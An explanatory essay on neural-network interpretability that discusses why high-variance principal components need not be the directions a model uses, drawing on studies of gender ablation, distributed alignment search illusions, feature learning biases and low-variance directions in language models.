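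That explanation is plausible, since gender and profession are correlated in biographies and a transformation learned from them can pick up both. But changing a single word can also make the rest of a biography diverge by chance. An equally large transformation unrelated to gender would show how much of the 40% is due to this chance effect. Pona and colleagues reduced the figure to 4% with a method that explicitly favours texts with the original profession, and the pronouns still changed about as often.

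Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) show the effect of ablating gender more clearly in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They generated pictures of people at work whose gender was impossible to see and asked vision-language models to guess it. They then removed a gender direction, the average embedding of female words minus that of male words, from only the hidden states that represent the image in one middle layer of Qwen2-VL-7B.

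| Occupation | "Female" answers before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

The model therefore appears to use something along this direction when it guesses. The effect was partial, as expected if gender is also present in other directions and layers. With 20 images per occupation, the change for librarians is two answers. The formula also set the coordinate to zero instead of its average. If the image representations all leaned somewhat toward the female end, this would shift every picture toward "male", including those with no information about gender.

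An experiment that added a gender direction instead of ablating one makes that explanation less likely. Marin-Llobet and colleagues built a second direction from pictures of visibly female and visibly male people and added it at the middle layers. For three occupations, the average share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% as they increased the strength of the added direction. A random vector of the same length changed the share by only a few percentage points. They report no such control for the ablation. The study shows that the model responds to gender directions, but because both directions were mean differences, it doesn't show that gender would be a leading principal component of the model's hidden states.

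### When an interchange activates a dormant pathway

Some researchers train a direction to make interchanges work. Distributed alignment search, the best-known method, adjusts the direction until replacing the base's coordinate with the source's gives the output that belongs to the source. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a direction can make interchanges work even if the network does not use it.

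The problem arises when one direction differs between the inputs but is ignored by later layers, while another could change the output but has the same value for both inputs, so it is normally dormant. For example, let the base be (−2, 0), the source (2, 0), and the output the second coordinate, h₂. Copying the whole state from the source to the base changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays at 0.

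We now interchange only the component along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The two states differ by (4, 0), of which (2, 2) lies along the diagonal. The base therefore becomes (0, 2), and the output rises from 0 to 2, because the interchange has turned part of the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the diagonal carries the attribute to the output.

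Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction inside a feed-forward block, a part of the network that processes each token separately. Interchanges along this direction seemed to control information about the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task. This pattern is especially likely in such blocks because they are usually several times wider than the hidden states they write to, so most of the directions inside them cannot affect anything later. The researchers also found a direction in the hidden states that passed further tests of its role, so they don't reject the method altogether.

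One check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the interchange. In the example, this leaves (0, 1). The base and the source do not differ along that direction, so the effect disappears.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also cover explanations that most people would consider correct. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a network to "use" a direction. One can also describe the example as two diagonals with opposite effects, 2 and −2, which normally cancel. In that description, the first diagonal is always active, and the interchange only separates it from its counterpart. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general account,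 because nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a network would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) base a general test on this cancellation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole state. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have the opposite effect on the output. This happens often in published results. On CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tasks, directions from distributed alignment search scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the entire state.

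Most of the excess arises because the usual training objective keeps rewarding a direction for making the source's answer more likely, even after its effect exceeds that of replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on film reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. This partly supports the 2024 reply's argument that the training setup was responsible.

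Principal components are partly protected from this problem because PCA does not use the output. A fully dormant direction has no variance, so every component with positive variance is perpendicular to it. In the two-coordinate example, the first component is (1, 0), and an interchange along it correctly has no effect. This protection depends on using the same kind of inputs throughout. If a researcher computes a component from chatbot roles and then applies it to mathematics questions, a direction that varied among the roles may be dormant among the questions.

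Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside the effect of any single direction. The comparison is exact only if the copied states include everything the output depends on. In their film review example, the adjective and the verb both express the sentiment. Copying only one word's hidden state at an early layer moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the other word still expressed the original opinion.

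## Why large variance is not the same as importance

In the four-word kinship example, gender explained 80% of the variance but had no effect on the parent score. Outputs in a real network usually depend at least slightly on many components. How much each component matters depends on both its variance and its weight in the output.

Suppose the output is a linear readout, w · h. Let vᵢ be a principal component and λᵢ its variance. Scores on different components are uncorrelated within the set, so their contributions to the variance of the output add up:

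Var(w · h) = Σ λᵢ(w · vᵢ)²

Here is an example with two components:

| Component | Variance | Share of the representation's variance | Weight, w · v | Contribution to the output's variance | Share of the output's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Second | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 92% |

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, defining importance as variance times sensitivity. PCA measures only the variance. A network can make up for a small difference in its hidden layer with a large weight. If two groups are 10 units apart along one direction and 1 unit apart along another, weights of 1 and 10 make both differences equally large in the output.

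### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks in which two features mattered equally. Each network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. One output had to copy a single input, A, and the other had to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

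easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The networks learned to compute both features perfectly on new inputs, and both outputs were linear readouts of the last hidden layer. Yet *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only around 5%.

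Both features were evenly split, so a tenfold difference in variance means that the two groups were about 3.2 times as far apart for the easy feature. The outputs compensated for this. When the researchers steered along each feature's mean-difference direction, the hard feature's output flipped with a smaller push than the easy feature's. Each direction changed only its own feature's output, except when the push was extremely large.

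On a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network just copied one input. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four components. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard one onto even later components.

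Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Some networks trained on the same hard features had representations that resembled each other less than they resembled those of networks that computed easy features.

### Why the easy feature had more variance

One cause was the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, just as deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns first. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the output was correct, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. To separate order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later. This narrowed the gap in variance, but the easy feature still had more.

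Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it could compute "X or Y, but not both" by checking that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or by detecting X without Y and Y without X separately. These intermediate steps produce different representations, and the value of the final feature accounts for only part of their variance.

To include the intermediate steps, the researchers measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs. A large gap between the two features remained when the network had learned them together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance.

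Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. The researchers suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they affect more of its updates. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because variance scales with p(1 − p), where p is the feature's prevalence. At the same distance between groups, this factor alone would give the rarer feature only 36% as much variance.

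These effects are not universal. In one experiment with ResNets, a type of image network, shape explained more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. In small networks trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the hard feature had slightly more variance. These tasks were artificial, so we can infer little about large language models from the exact percentages. But in 2024, Fel and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

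In principle, a network could even use information that leaves no readable trace in its representations. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Here is a very simple version for adding two bits, a and b, modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Hide the bits by adding secret random bits, k and l. The sum of the hidden bits is

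(a + k) + (b + l) = (a + b) + (k + l)

Anyone who knows k + l can recover a + b. If the secret bits are new each time, each hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the original bit was, so neither PCA nor a probe could recover a or b from the hidden bits alone.

Fully homomorphic encryption can reliably perform any calculation built from additions and multiplications without readable representations. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints push neural networks toward simpler representations. The example shows only that a system can compute this way, not that trained networks do.

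### Simplified models on new data

One way to test whether directions with little variance matter is to remove them and see whether the network's behavior changes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks on strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the opening bracket that matches it.

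The networks did this with attention, in which each position in the string has a query vector and a key vector, and each query is matched against earlier keys to determine how much weight those positions get. The researchers projected these vectors onto their leading singular vectors, which is PCA without centring. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the originals remained almost perfect, but the simplified networks often made different predictions. Even with eight dimensions, they failed on some strings with 11 or 12 levels of nesting that the originals handled correctly.

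The leading directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even level. This was often enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones required finer distinctions.

Networks trained to complete Java code gave similar results. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest when the code repeated a name used earlier. Simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement on such names to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also help to predict the right bracket.

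Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The familiar data may not have varied along the directions needed for the new data, in which case a broader sample would help. Or the important features may have varied only weakly in the familiar data, like the hard feature in the previous experiment, and a broader sample might then not help. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time.

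### Low-variance directions in language models

Several studies from 2026 tested larger models. In GPT-2, Salfati kept the 8 components with the most variance in a group of middle layers and removed the other 760. The 8 components explained about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a perfect model would score 1. Even when Salfati kept 256 components, which explained about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was 145.

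A few enormous values can make the percentage of variance explained look impressive. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a combination of a few learned directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the approximation explained 99.96% of the variance. But nearly all of that variance lay along the first principal component, and the approximation missed 33% of the variance outside it.

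Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two components explained 90% of the variance in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, but removing the variation along them had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Quemy then pushed the hidden states by the same distance along three sets of eight directions. The average change in the predicted probabilities was 0.12 nats (a unit of information) for the directions with the most variance, 0.56 for random directions, and 6.0 for directions chosen for their effect on the predictions. The last figure is large by design, so the comparison with random directions is more informative.

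The rarest words depended most on the many weaker directions. Quemy compressed the hidden states into a small number of coordinates chosen to preserve the model's predictions. With only 8 coordinates, the model still predicted 34% of tokens about as well as before. Another 39% needed more than 128, and these were more often rare.

A direction's effect also depends on which outputs we measure. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Raising both words' scores equally doesn't change which one the model prefers, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the directions in the final hidden state that have the least effect on the scores when every word in the vocabulary counts equally. In ten models, changes along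 these directions moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, yet altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. These directions often affect the difference between the two most likely words. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra prediction error, so the average is somewhat misleading. Xu selected the directions by their effect on the scores, so this result concerns the weights in the readout formula, not the variances.

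*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers identified directions that each make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. They split the model's vector for each concept into a part built from these directions and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6–7% of the variance.

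The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the speech-related part of the concept's representation with that of another sport. The new sport became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder instead, with the change scaled to the same size, did this in only 5%. We should expect some advantage for the speech-related directions, because the researchers chose them for their effect on words. The model could still write fluently and understand its input when the speech-related part was suppressed, so the rest of the representation is clearly important too.

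### What the leading components do carry

Some of Quemy's results also support the leading components. The table shows the perplexity of six models when their last hidden state is reduced to 32 directions.

| Model | Unchanged | 32 directions with the most variance | 32 directions chosen to preserve the output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 29.3 | 269 | 236 |
| GPT-2 medium | 22.0 | 291 | 251 |
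| Pythia-70m | 50.4 | 276 | 285 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.2 | 183 | 189 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.7 | 233 | 246 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.1 | 219 | 226 |

Keeping only 32 directions badly damaged every model. Choosing them by variance did slightly better than the alternative in the Pythia and Qwen models and only moderately worse in GPT-2, even though GPT-2's first two components were nearly useless. With 32 random directions, perplexity rose to about 29,000, so the leading components as a group contained far more useful information than a random selection. Salfati did not report a comparison with another set of eight directions, so much of the damage in the eight-direction test may also have come from keeping so few.

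SliceGPT makes models smaller by removing the directions with the least variance, again without centring. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) tested SliceGPT on several models. Removing 10% of the directions from Phi-3 Medium lowered its average accuracy on standard tests only from 72.95% to 72.84%.

Their own method also considers how sensitive the output is. For a single direction u, it calculates

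(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu)

where C measures how much the hidden states vary and H how strongly the output responds. This extends the readout formula to outputs that are not linear. The advantage was clearest when they removed more. With 30% of the directions gone from Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose from 11.76 to 57.17 with SliceGPT, but only to 30.14 with the new method.

Useful information can also be concentrated in a moderate number of components. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) studied language models reading sequences produced by a process with a hidden state. Probes on the first 64 to 128 components could recover most of the information about the probability an ideal observer would assign to each possible state, and adding more components helped little.

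Individual leading components also sometimes have clear effects. In a case study in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the first component at certain layers mainly changed the format of a model's answer. The second and third affected how the model reasoned, while the next seven had little influence. In Lu and colleagues' work, the first component also affected how readily chatbots adopted other personas.

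Delisle and Tan found that removing the first component increased prediction error far more than removing a random direction in all eight models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error rose from 2.60 to 4.61. But a random direction is a weak control for ablation. In several models, most of the increase disappeared when they replaced the component with its average at the same token position instead of removing it. The component's contribution in those models was mostly positional, so it was important to the model without being a sign of a meaningful attribute.

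Lampinen and colleagues ask whether "bias" is the right word for the unequal variances. The easy and hard features require different computations, and a feature with a large variance can influence what a system learns next. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the networks' representations and both features were good predictors of the label, the classifiers relied more on the easy one, which had the larger variance.

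Lampinen and colleagues worry mainly about bias in researchers' conclusions. Researchers tend to study the features that are easiest to find, and even careful interventions may test only features that PCA or a similar method has already revealed. Ignoring variance would not solve this, because many low-variance directions are noise. In the paper's two-output network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer are irrelevant to the outputs.

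### Gender and generation

None of these experiments tested gender or generation, but they suggest why one might explain more variance than the other. A single word such as "she", "mother" or "Mr" is often enough to determine gender, and a word such as "grandmother" also indicates generation. Whether two people belong to the same generation is harder to determine, because the network has to compare them. In image networks, Lampinen and colleagues found that the properties of one object generally explained more variance than whether two other objects shared a property, although the difference nearly vanished close to the output. A network could therefore determine gender and relative generation equally well, while gender explains more of the variance because it is simpler and learned earlier.

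An attribute that ranks low in variance can still have a large effect on an output. In the four-word example, gender has four times the variance of generation, but an output still varies more with generation if its weight for generation is more than twice its weight for gender. An attribute can also matter mainly in unusual cases, such as distinguishing a niece from a great-niece, which contribute little to the variance of a broad sample.

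Gender explained very little of the variance in Parde and colleagues' face recognition network, but a classifier could usually identify a person's gender from the network's representations. Only an intervention could show whether the network used that information.
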